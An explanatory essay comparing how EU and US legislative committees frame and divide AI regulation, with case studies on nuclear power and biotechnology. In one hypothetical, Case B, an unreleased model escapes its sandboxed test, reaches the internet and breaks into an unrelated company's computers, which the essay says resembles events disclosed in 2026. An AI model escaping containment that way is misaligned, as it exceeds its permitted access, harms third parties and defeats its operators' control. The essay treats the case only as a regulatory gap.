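# How the Framing of AI Decides Which Risks Are Regulated in the EU and the US

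## Frames, committees and the harms at issue

A legislature can treat artificial intelligence (AI) as several different subjects. A company sells an AI system as a product, an employer uses one to decide who gets an interview, and a government counts on the whole industry for growth or military strength. Whoever proposes a law has to decide which of these the law is about. That choice is the frame, which defines the problem, who causes it and what kind of remedy fits. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call it a policy image.

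How a bill frames AI affects which legislators work on it in the European Parliament and the US Congress, because committees do most of the work on a bill and each has authority over only certain subjects. A bill about unsafe products goes to one committee, while a bill about discrimination or defence goes to another. Their members know different bodies of law and tend to use the tools they know. It is an open question how much this affects which harms a finished law covers, compared with party control, lobbying or an alarming event.

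### The law in late 2026

The EU has a general law on AI. The US has no comprehensive federal one.

The European law is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists four levels of risk. The Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as the safety components of surgical robots and software that sorts CVs, are legal, but suppliers must meet a set of requirements before selling them. Chatbots have lighter disclosure duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters have none. A separate chapter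 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter; the Council and the Parliament added it, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

Much of the Act does not apply yet. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in June 2026 the Council and the Parliament postponed them, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

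The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Congress had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were enacted as provisions in spending or defence acts, and much of what passed concerned research or the government's own use of AI. In the 2025 session, at least 48 state legislatures considered more than 1,000 bills that mentioned AI.

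Since then Congress has produced drafts, including one that the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte put forward in June 2026. It would block state AI laws for three years, an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way to do it. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) gave even lower odds, reporting that the only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned consumers' electricity bills. After the elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible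 Approach*, sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the members of the new Congress, but a president likely to veto it. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome a light touch, but the point about the veto does not depend on that preference.

### How a proposal becomes law

In the EU, normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. It sends the text to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, and the elected Parliament, which has 720 members. Both must agree on the same wording. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a working party of national experts in the Council goes through the technical points, and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones. Ministers may then adopt a "general approach", which indicates the Council's likely position.

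The Parliament gives the proposal to a lead committee, which appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's amendments and speaks for it on the file. The other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the work and negotiate. When a proposal touches several subjects, other committees can give opinions, or two or more committees can meet and vote together under the joint committee procedure, according to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*. The committee votes on its report and can also decide to open negotiations straight away, with the report as the Parliament's mandate.

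Those negotiations are the trilogue, a series of closed meetings between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the evolving compromise. Once they reach a deal, the lead committee votes on it as a whole, and it then goes to plenary, the full Parliament. Members may still propose amendments there, but any amendment that passed would reopen negotiations with the Council.

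The full Parliament can object earlier, when a committee announces its negotiating mandate, and a tenth of the members can force a vote. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) reports that committees adopted 187 mandates in the 2019–2024 term. Members challenged 20 of them, and every challenge failed. In the same term, Parliament and the Council settled 86% of files at first reading and the rest early in the second. The procedure also has a third reading, with a formal conciliation committee, but it has fallen out of use.

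The American process has more stages at which a bill can fail, and most bills never get past the first, committee review. Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker, advised by a nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it and names one as primary. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates in it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it could pursue, and the chair picks the few that get attention. A chosen bill may have a hearing with witnesses. It then goes to a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

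On the House floor, the majority's leaders control the schedule. In the Senate, a minority can hold up almost any bill by filibuster, extended debate that usually takes three-fifths of senators to end. Both chambers must pass the same text, sometimes after a conference committee reconciles their versions. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so members usually have to accommodate the president's position when drafting bills.

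Committees matter in both systems partly because of their expertise. Members of Congress, for example, often serve on the same few committees for many years. Committees in Congress can also block a bill by not acting on it, a power known as gatekeeping. Committees in the European Parliament are powerful because their reports so often become the position of the whole Parliament. Only the Commission can propose European laws, so a proposal reaches Parliament with a frame already in place, and committees amend from there. In Congress, rival bills with rival frames can sit in different committees at the same time. Party leaders limit the power of congressional committees. They plan what reaches the floor in both chambers, and in the House they have a good deal of power to decide it.

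### Four frames

When legislators treat AI as a matter of product safety, they see the problem as a dangerous product on the market. The manufacturer has a duty to make the product safe before sale for everyone who might use it or be near it. The usual tools are technical requirements, tests, certificates and inspectors who can order a product off the shelves. The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices this way, under a common system called the New Legislative Framework, and the drafters of the AI Act adopted much of its method. The Congressional Research Service cites a definition from the International Organization for Standardization that gives an idea of what counts as harm under this approach. It covers damage to human life, health, property or the environment, a list that does not easily cover being denied a job interview by a biased program.

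The rights-protection frame focuses on the people affected by decisions made with AI, such as those about a loan, a job or a police check. The harm is that a decision is unfair or intrudes on someone's private life. The organisation using the system and its supplier both owe a duty to that person, who should be able to find out what happened and contest it. The European Commission justifies the AI Act partly on the grounds that often nobody can establish why a system reached its result, which makes it difficult to tell whether it has put someone at an unfair disadvantage. American legislators also used this frame in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress but never passed. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies assess how their automated decisions affect consumers.

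When AI is framed as industrial policy, the problem is economic. The country builds or uses too little AI, foreign rivals are ahead, or regulation is slowing domestic firms down. The government's duty is to industry, which it owes research money, computing power, and fewer and clearer rules. Legal obligations on developers are treated mainly as a cost. When the Council adopted the 2026 postponement, the minister speaking for it called the vote a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes the same vocabulary of simplification and burden reduction, and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". But the same package also banned AI-generated sexual images, so a law's framing is not a complete guide to its contents.

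National security competes with all three frames. Here the danger is a hostile state or a terrorist group, and developers have a duty to tell their own government what they are building, let officials test it and keep it from such adversaries. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a defence production statute to make companies report on certain models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service saw federal attention shifting from safety towards security. In the EU, the national security frame serves largely to exempt uses from regulation. Under *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), military, defence and national security uses fall outside the AI Act, whether a public body or a private company carries them out. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*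 (2024) describes the line between national security and ordinary public security as difficult to draw in practice.

Most laws mix frames, at least in their opening lines. The AI Act's stated purpose, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter I*, combines a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The first recital of the 2026 amending regulation, on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, repeats the list and adds innovation. To find out which frame prevailed, one has to look past the preamble to what the law requires and of whom.

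### From a harm to a legal obligation

A law can describe a harm at length without obliging anyone to prevent it. A legal obligation has four parts: an addressee, the person or company that must act; a trigger, the circumstance in which the obligation begins; the duty itself; and an enforcer, an authority or court that can act on a breach. Voluntary guidelines, which the Congressional Research Service found in many of the AI bills before Congress, have no enforcer and usually lack the force of the other three parts.

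The AI Act's rules for the most capable models have all four. The addressee is the company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The trigger is the model's capability, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* summarizes the duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. The enforcer is the Commission, through its AI Office. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, also had all four, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers of models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost to test them before release, and allowed the state attorney general to sue.

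The hardest harms to place are catastrophic risk and loss of control. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and each bill sets its own threshold. SB 1047 listed "critical harms", such as those from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made with a model's help, or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Either can happen without the other, since a terrorist might cause a catastrophe with a model that does as instructed, and a model might escape its operators' control without hurting anybody.

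The EU's "systemic risk" matches neither exactly. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks specific to the most capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It is broad enough to include many harms besides mass casualties, and it does not mention loss of control by name.

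### Two cases

In Case A, a software company sells employers a hiring tool that reads CVs, compares them with past hiring data and gives recruiters a ranked list. The tool ranks women lower than men with equivalent records. Recruiters can ignore the list, but they usually start at the top.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, classifies nearly the same program as high-risk and notes that it may rank candidates of one gender lower. The recruiter's discretion does not change the classification, because the ranking is a main input to the decision. The classification depends on the tool's purpose, so a program that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the high-risk category, even though it too may affect who gets the job. From December 2027, both the software company and the employer would have duties. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*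 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists bias testing and human oversight among them. The US has no comparable federal duty specific to AI, though federal law has long forbidden employers to discriminate by sex, whether or not they use software.

In Case B, an AI company is testing an unreleased model on its own computers, in an environment with no authorised route to the outside. During the test the model finds a way out, reaches the internet and breaks into the computers of an unrelated business, without anyone telling it to. AI companies disclosed events of this kind in 2026.

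It is unclear whether the AI Act applies here. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The company meant to keep the evaluation internal, but it ended on an outsider's server, so it is unclear whether it counts as real-world testing.

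## How framing an issue changes who decides it

Political scientists developed the theory by studying older issues: nuclear reactors, pesticides, cigarettes and genetically modified crops. In the first step, the way people describe an issue affects which institution takes it up. In the second, that institution affects the rules that result. The evidence is better for the first step.

### Who joins the fight

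E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a political conflict depends on how many people join it. The losing side wants an audience because newcomers may change the balance, so the winning side would rather keep the dispute private. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the research that followed, Cairney (2011) describes how insiders keep others away by presenting the problem as largely solved, dull, or too technical for anyone without training.

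Baumgartner and Jones built on this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They call a settled arrangement among insiders a policy monopoly. It consists of the few committees, agencies and interest groups that make the decisions, and a widely accepted policy image that justifies leaving the matter to them. The image and the venue (the institution with authority to decide) support each other as long as nobody disturbs either.

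In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain how such an arrangement breaks down. Most issues have many aspects, and people attend to one or a few at a time. Policy can shift sharply, even if nobody's preferences have changed, when attention moves from one aspect, such as cheap electricity, to another, such as accidents. The new image gives people in other institutions a reason to claim a say. Their hearings and rulings spread the image further, which draws in more institutions. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback.

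Baumgartner and Jones's main case is nuclear power. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, they recall the 1950s promise of electricity "too cheap to meter". Congress had by then put nuclear matters in the hands of one panel, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the panel had exclusive jurisdiction over all nuclear bills, civilian and military, and no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to legislate. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to talk about safety instead, including at public hearings on reactor licences. A new environmental statute let them go to court, and judges applied it to licences the government had already granted. More congressional committees held hearings, which became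 increasingly critical, and states used planning law to delay construction. The U.S. Congress (1977) abolished the Joint Committee and gave its functions to other committees. By the end of the decade, American utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

The best-known accident, at Three Mile Island, happened in 1979, after most of this change, so an alarming event cannot be the whole explanation. Money might explain more of it, since electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock while construction costs rose. One case is not enough to separate these economic effects from the effect of nuclear power's changed image.

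The book covers eight issues. On tobacco, for instance, hearings in health committees came to outnumber those in agriculture committees, which had long protected the crop. But the authors picked the issues, and several are famous for having changed, so they may not be typical. Cairney describes a later project that addressed this worry with some 400,000 observations on budgets, laws and hearings. It found that American budgets mostly change very little from year to year and occasionally change enormously. That fits a theory of limited attention, but budget figures don't measure how anyone framed an issue, so they are weak evidence that reframing caused the changes.

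### Who gets the bill

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King, 1994) explains how bills in Congress are assigned to committees. A committee's mandate comes partly from the written rules of the House or Senate and partly from precedent, since a committee that has received a bill on a subject has a claim to later bills on it. A bill on a new subject must also be referred within 24 hours. The parliamentarians, who in practice make the referral, go by "the weight of the bill" and look for the committee whose existing subjects are closest. Their decisions are binding, and a former committee staff director told King that if you lose with them, "you've lost forever".

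Sponsors know the referral rule and draft bills with it in mind. In Congress, a frame therefore has to appear in the text of a bill to affect its referral. The agency the bill names or the statute it amends matters more than speeches about its purpose.

King tested the idea on the House Commerce Committee, using hearings from 1947 to 1990. At the start, more than 90% of the committee's hearing activity concerned subjects that House rules assigned to it. By 1974, more than a third concerned subjects outside that assignment. Over the period it gained 133 new subjects by precedent, about three a year, and 110 of them came up together with a bill on a subject it already controlled. Its authority over health policy began with shipping, then extended to quarantine at ports and to hospitals for merchant seamen. Those hospitals treated victims of exploding steamboat boilers, and by about 1900 the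 committee could claim health in general. King chose Commerce because it had the strongest reputation for expansion, so the figures probably overstate how much committees usually expand.

On this account, most fights over committee jurisdiction concern new issues, because the rules protect established jurisdictions well. In the 1970s no committee had authority over energy conservation or a national energy strategy. The Commerce Committee held hearings, collected referrals, and had the subject written into the House rules in 1980. Early bills on a new technology are therefore important even when they seem minor, because they set precedents for jurisdiction.

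In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, first presented in 1985, Shepsle and Weingast asked why other members let a committee hold back a bill. A House majority can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, but it seldom tries. The usual explanation was mutual deference, with each committee leaving the others alone. Shepsle and Weingast thought members would be too tempted to break such a bargain for deference alone to explain this. Their explanation was the conference committee at the end of the process, whose members come almost entirely from the committees that handled the bill in each chamber. Among conferences that reached agreement between 1981 and 1983, members from outside those committees took part in about 1% of cases or fewer. If a majority overrides a committee at the start, the committee's members can still let the bill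 die in conference.

Congress now holds few formal conferences, so this support for committee power is weaker than it was. Discharge petitions can also get a bill past a committee. In November 2025 one forced the House to vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and the bill became law within days. The argument may fit the European Parliament better. Shepsle and Weingast conjecture that committees will be weak wherever they do not lead the bargaining between two chambers. In trilogues, the lead committee's negotiators lead the bargaining for the Parliament, so members who want to change a committee's text have to consider that these negotiators will also bargain over the final version.

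### Moving an issue elsewhere

People who keep losing in one venue have a reason to try another. Baumgartner and Jones call this venue shopping. In the 1960s, American environmental groups that were losing before a federal regulator went to members of Congress who had not been involved and won a statute that also gave them better access to the courts.

Virginie Guiraudon's 2000 article on European migration policy describes government officials doing the same thing. Interior ministries that wanted tighter border controls faced opposition from judges and rival ministries at home, so they took the subject to meetings between European governments, where few of those opponents could follow. Schattschneider's losers look for a larger audience, but these officials wanted a smaller one, so moving an issue into a technical forum is also venue shopping. Sarah Pralle's 2003 study of Canadian forest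 campaigners, who took their fight with loggers abroad, argues that groups often choose a venue by experiment or because it suits their idea of themselves, and not by calculating where they would do best.

Sebastiaan Princen applied these ideas to the EU in *Agenda-Setting in the European Union* (2009). Supporters of an EU measure must win attention for it and also persuade others that the problem is one for the EU. Every EU law needs a legal basis in the treaties. The power to harmonise the single market is among the broadest, so drafters often have reason to describe a danger as a barrier to trade. The EU's Court of Justice limits this approach, and in 2000 it annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising because most of the ban did nothing to help trade.

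### Biotechnology in Congress and in Brussels

The studies closest to AI concern biotechnology, which also arrived as a new technique with uses in many industries and no obvious committee.

*Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate, 2006) used hearings to measure 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology, and found that committees with broad mandates were more active than those with a narrow focus. King's account would predict this, since a committee that covers many subjects can more easily find one that borders on something new.

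However, Sheingate's result is a better guide to who will talk about AI than to who will regulate it, because a committee can hold hearings on an issue without legislating on it. *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures* (Lewallen 2018) studies a House select committee on energy and global warming that raised attention to both subjects although it had no power to legislate. The Niskanen Center's *Do congressional committees still make policy* reports that hearings are much less likely to concern legislation than they were in the 1980s, and that committees advance a smaller share of the bills they receive.

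In the EU the contest begins earlier, inside the Commission, before there is a legislative text. *Framing Biotechnology Policy in the European Union* (Daviter, 2012) traces 20 years of EU biotechnology policy. It finds that the framing of the issue affected turf wars between Commission departments and the rise and decline of the main interest organisations, and later set off some of the hardest stand-offs between EU institutions in recent history. *Schattschneider in Brussels* (Daviter, 2009) draws on Schattschneider to explain why the Commission lost control of the issue. The conflict spread after years of argument over what the issue was about. Following one field over decades makes the order of events clear, but without a second field for comparison, it cannot show how much was specific to genetically modified food.

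### The same maize under two frames

Take a maize plant into which a company has inserted a bacterial gene, so that the plant makes a protein poisonous to certain insects.

One can say that the danger of a genetically modified crop lies in the process used to make it. Engineers have made an organism that could not have arisen by ordinary breeding, and once it is in a field it may spread or cross with other plants. Seen this way, the problem is environmental, and the Commission's environment department led the drafting of the EU's 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms, which the Parliament's environment committee handled. The directive defined these organisms by how they were made and required a risk assessment and official consent before any release. Its 2001 replacement limited consents to ten years and required companies to monitor the crop after sale. Rules on labelling and tracing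 ingredients through the food chain followed in 2003. By then, according to Tiberghien and Papic, the EU had the most rigorous rules of this kind in the world, though the policy remained unstable.

Another view is that what matters is the product, a crop that contains an insecticide and will end up as food, rather than the process used to make it. The Reagan administration took this view in 1986 and told agencies to use existing laws. The Department of Agriculture checked whether the plant might be a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency treated the protein as a pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration looked at the food. In the House, the Agriculture Committee kept its jurisdiction over plant pests and pesticides, and Energy and Commerce kept food safety. Members introduced bills for a separate biotechnology law in the 1980s, but none passed. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration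 has treated genetically modified foods much like other foods, and consultation before sale has been voluntary. When Congress legislated on labels in 2016, the agriculture committees wrote a disclosure rule that also displaced stricter state laws.

Breeders can make a crop tolerate weedkiller by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, and engineers can do it by inserting a gene. The EU exempts the older methods and regulates the inserted gene, whereas the US mainly considers the resulting plant. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011) describes two distinct paradigms, whose differences were plain by the time the US complained to the World Trade Organization.

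Framing is probably not the only cause. Europe also went through the mad cow crisis of 1996, which damaged trust in food regulators, and US farmers had a lot of modified maize to export. The timing gives the framing explanation some support, because the EU chose its process rule in 1990, before either factor could have had much effect. The crisis is a more plausible cause of the later, stricter rules.

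Brussels has since changed how it frames biotechnology, and events so far fit the theory. In July 2025 the Parliament passed a resolution presenting biotechnology as a matter of competitiveness. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) lists the industry committee as responsible for it. The Commission followed in December 2025 with a package to strengthen the sector. Meunier's *The Council of the EU wants to speed up the release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ministers backed negotiations on one part of the package, looser conditions for releasing modified micro-organisms.

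The choice of venue explains the outcome less well for gene-edited plants. The European Parliament's environment committee kept the file, and in January 2026 it voted to deregulate. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology* (2026), a campaign group's protest against the vote, cites estimates that more than 90% of these plants could reach the market without a mandatory environmental assessment. The same committee had defended the strict rules for years, but its membership had changed, and the Parliament had moved to the right in the 2024 election. Party control probably explains the vote better than the venue does.

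### How a risk falls between committees

A risk can be serious and well known and still not be covered by any law. Committees can cause this in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

A risk is *unclaimed* when no committee takes it up. In the record, members or witnesses would mention the danger, but no committee would have held a hearing on a bill about it, drafted text or asked for the file. A risk does not count as unclaimed if a committee considered a duty and voted it down. King's work suggests that popular subjects are soon claimed, because ambitious chairs look for them. A risk that stays unclaimed for years probably either brings a chair little credit or has no plausible connection to any committee's existing work.

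A risk is *contested* when several committees take it up and block each other. Overlap alone does not prove this, since many bills go to two committees and come out intact. Evidence of blocking would be rival bills that stall at the same time, disputes over referral, or a committee holding up a text until it gets its share. King notes that in the 1983–84 Congress the House passed 7.2% of bills sent jointly to several committees, against nearly 17% of those sent to one. Blocking may not explain this gap, because a parliamentarian told King that many jointly referred bills had no chance of passing anyway, so there was no harm in giving every committee a piece. Contested bills can also still pass. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2013) argues that fights over jurisdiction generally make the result more moderate.

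A risk is *narrowed* when one committee acts but covers only the part of the danger that fits its frame. This is the hardest outcome to notice, because a law exists. Signs of it include a harm that appears in the preamble or the hearings but not in the operative articles, and a legal trigger that leaves out the worst cases. For example, the US Department of Agriculture's authority over engineered crops rested on plant pests. Early engineers routinely used genetic material from pests, so the rule covered nearly every engineered crop. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no power to regulate a company's weedkiller-tolerant grass made without such material, although the worry about resistant grass spreading was the same as before.

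### Do frames only dress up interests?

An obvious objection is that people choose the frame that suits them. A chip maker will talk about competitiveness and a civil rights group about discrimination, as anyone who knew what each wanted could have predicted. On this view, the frame is only a way of presenting existing interests, and researchers are wrong to treat it as a cause.

Some evidence supports the objection. In de Figueiredo's theory, which the paper tests on internet copyright bills from 1999 and 2000, legislators propose something other than what they really want in order to win jurisdiction. *Structure of Policy Conflict (2006)* starts from the well-known puzzle that most policy questions are complicated, yet votes in Congress are extremely predictable. By the time Congress votes, a question with many sides has usually become partisan.

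But legislators who make concessions to get a bill to a particular committee must think that committee is worth it. This version of the objection therefore supports the theory's second step, that venues affect outcomes. It weakens the first step more, because a frame may be only a way for an interest to reach a friendly committee. Partisan voting is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because floor votes cover only the bills and clauses that survive to that stage. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) go further, attributing failures that others blame on partisanship, such as Congress not renewing programmes on time, to committees' limited capacity to process information.

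The best evidence for the stronger claim, that frames have some force of their own, comes from cases where an interest group lost even though its goals had not changed. The nuclear and tobacco industries wanted the same things in 1980 as in 1955 and had plenty of money to pursue them. The Commission helped to define biotechnology as an issue and then lost control of it. Interests probably determine who promotes which frame, but they have less influence on who else finds it persuasive or on what a committee does with the subject once it has it. The gene-editing vote shows that a change of members can matter more than either frames or interests.

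### What the theory predicts for AI

The theory predicts that the committee a bill goes to will depend more on how the bill is drafted than on the harm its sponsors want to prevent. If two bills address the same danger, but one is written as product law and the other as a defence measure, they should go to different committees and come back with different duties, similar to those each committee already administers.

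Coverage should follow the same pattern. At least two kinds of committee can claim the hiring tool in Case A, because it is a product on sale and it treats identifiable people unfairly. The danger is that they will compete for it. Case B, the unreleased model that broke out of its test environment and into a stranger's computers, fits no committee well. Nobody had put the model on the market, it had not turned down any applicant, and no foreign enemy was involved. A committee responsible for computer crime might take up the break-in, but it would look for a human culprit and find only a company running a test. The theory predicts that committees will leave such a risk unclaimed or narrow it.

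Attempts to regulate a risk should also fail differently in the two systems. In the EU, a lead committee is expected to report on each Commission proposal, so a risk mentioned in the proposal is unlikely to be ignored altogether and more likely to be narrowed. In Congress, chairs can block bills and members can introduce rival ones, so more risks should be claimed by no committee or contested by several. Sheingate's work suggests that committees with broad jurisdictions should hold the most hearings on advanced AI, but they won't necessarily pass anything.

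It would count against the theory if committees with quite different mandates imposed much the same duties, or if a single committee reversed itself whenever the majority changed, as the environment committee may have done on gene editing. It would also count against the theory if a duty to prevent catastrophe became law by a route no committee's mandate explains, for instance because party leaders or heads of government insisted on it. The AI Act's late-added chapter on general-purpose models already poses this last problem, because it covers dangers that product law handles poorly.

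## How the European Parliament divides AI law among its committees

The European Parliament has twice had to decide which committees should handle AI legislation, in 2021 for the AI Act and in late 2025 for the amending law known as the omnibus. Both times, committees challenged the proposed assignment. The Parliament keeps a written list of each committee's subjects, so one can check whether the assignments matched it.

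### Who assigns a proposal

The Parliament's President refers each proposal to a committee based on the mandates listed in Annex VI of the Rules of Procedure. Two features of a proposal usually suggest which committee will receive it.

Two things hint at which committee will receive a proposal, though neither is in the rule on referral. For the AI Act, they pointed to three committees. The first hint is the legal basis in the treaties. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, on harmonising the single market, which points to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). It also rests on Article 16, on personal data, a subject of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The second hint is the Commission department that drafted the text, since departments and committees get used to working together. The AI Act came from the department for digital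 technology, whose subjects overlap heavily with those of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE).

When committees disagreed, the Conference of Committee Chairs made a recommendation. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, then had six weeks to decide. If it did nothing, the recommendation stood. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024) shows the old and new wordings side by side. Party leaders have the last word in the Parliament, unlike in Congress, where a nonpartisan parliamentarian has it in practice. A bargain between parties can therefore send a proposal to one committee even when another's mandate fits it better.

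### What the mandates cover

The committee mandates that applied to the AI Act date from January 2014, and the European Parliament (2023) reprinted them in the May 2023 edition of its rules.

IMCO is responsible for the free movement of goods, "including the harmonisation of technical standards", the digital single market and consumers' economic interests. LIBE covers fundamental rights, personal data, police cooperation and criminal law. ITRE covers industrial policy, research, the application of new technologies, and information technology, including its "security aspects". The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) covers civil law, company law, intellectual property and "ethical questions related to new technologies".

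None of the four mandates mentions large-scale accidents or the control of AI systems, and none of the 20 mandates in that edition mentions AI. The closest entries concern specific sources of danger: nuclear safety for ITRE, terrorism for LIBE, and civil protection and the health aspects of bioterrorism for the environment committee. Only JURI's entry on ethical questions is broad enough to cover the behaviour of an advanced AI system, and it required JURI to share the subject with other committees.

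The law can cover a harm despite a gap in the committees' mandates, as the hiring tool in Case A illustrates. LIBE handles discrimination, except when it is based on sex or occurs at work. The employment committee handles discrimination at work, except when it is based on sex. Under these mandates, a program that ranks women below equally qualified men therefore belongs to the women's rights committee. Neither that committee nor the employment committee was among the seven that Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) counted as working on the AI Act. The law covers hiring tools anyway, because the Commission had put recruitment software on its list of high-risk uses before the Parliament saw the text. The 2021 proposal did not do the same for catastrophic and loss-of-control risks. When the Commission leaves out a danger, a committee has to raise it, and a mandate that mentions the subject would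 help.

### Two ways of sharing a law

Under the rules of the 2019–2024 term, committees with overlapping claims could share a file in two main ways.

In the joint committee procedure, several committees led together. Each appointed a rapporteur, the rapporteurs wrote a single draft report, and the members of all the committees debated and voted on it in joint meetings. The Conference of Presidents could order this procedure when a matter was of major importance and fell "indissociably" within the mandates of several committees.

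In the associated committee procedure, one committee led and another had special rights over parts of the text. If the associated committee had exclusive competence over a part, the lead committee had to accept its amendments to that part without a vote. If competence was shared, the lead committee could reject the amendments, but the associated committee could put them to the full Parliament. A committee that only gave an opinion had neither right, and the lead committee could vote down all its suggestions.

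A committee with exclusive competence over an article could write that article even if it did not lead the work on the law. The Parliament used both procedures at once for the AI Act.

### The dispute over the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament at first assigned it to IMCO alone, which fitted the main legal basis and the proposal's product-law design, but several other committees objected. In mid-October, *AI regulation* (2021), from the news service Table.Media, reported that negotiations in the Parliament had not begun and that a proposed compromise seemed to have restarted the conflict.

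The Conference of Presidents settled the matter on 1 December, more than seven months after the proposal. Table.Media reported that it had split the lead between IMCO and LIBE. The deadlines in the rules before the later reform add up to about four months if the committee chairs meet monthly, so they evidently did little to speed up the decision.

The settlement gave the product frame and the rights frame equal standing. LIBE had a good formal case, since the proposal regulated police use of facial recognition and rested partly on the treaty's data protection article. But the decision also suited the political groups, because a second lead committee meant a second rapporteur. The social democrat Brando Benifei became rapporteur for IMCO and the liberal Dragoș Tudorache for LIBE. The record isn't enough to fully separate the two motives, but it shows that members thought the assignment worth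 seven months of delay. They would hardly have accepted that delay if they had expected every committee to produce the same law.

The work sped up after that but was still slow. The European Parliament (2022) published the rapporteurs' draft on 20 April 2022, nearly a year after the proposal. By the end of June the two committees were debating some 3,000 amendments, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Their final report, published by the European Parliament (2023), is dated 22 May 2023.

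The delay may also have affected the content of the rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the two committees were still negotiating. If they had started in the summer of 2021, the Parliament might have settled its position before general-purpose models became a political issue, although it and the Council could still have added rules on them in the trilogue.

### Who got which articles

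The other committees received parts of the text. *KI-VO* (2023), a table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the division using the article numbers in the Commission's proposal. The firm's *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024) converts these to the final numbering.

JURI had exclusive competence over four articles: Article 13, on the information suppliers of high-risk systems must give to the organisations using them; Article 14, on human oversight; Article 52 (now 50), on telling people they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake; and Article 69 (now 95), on voluntary codes of conduct. ITRE had exclusive competence over Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55 (now 62), on help for small firms and start-ups. The Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) shared competence over Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk.

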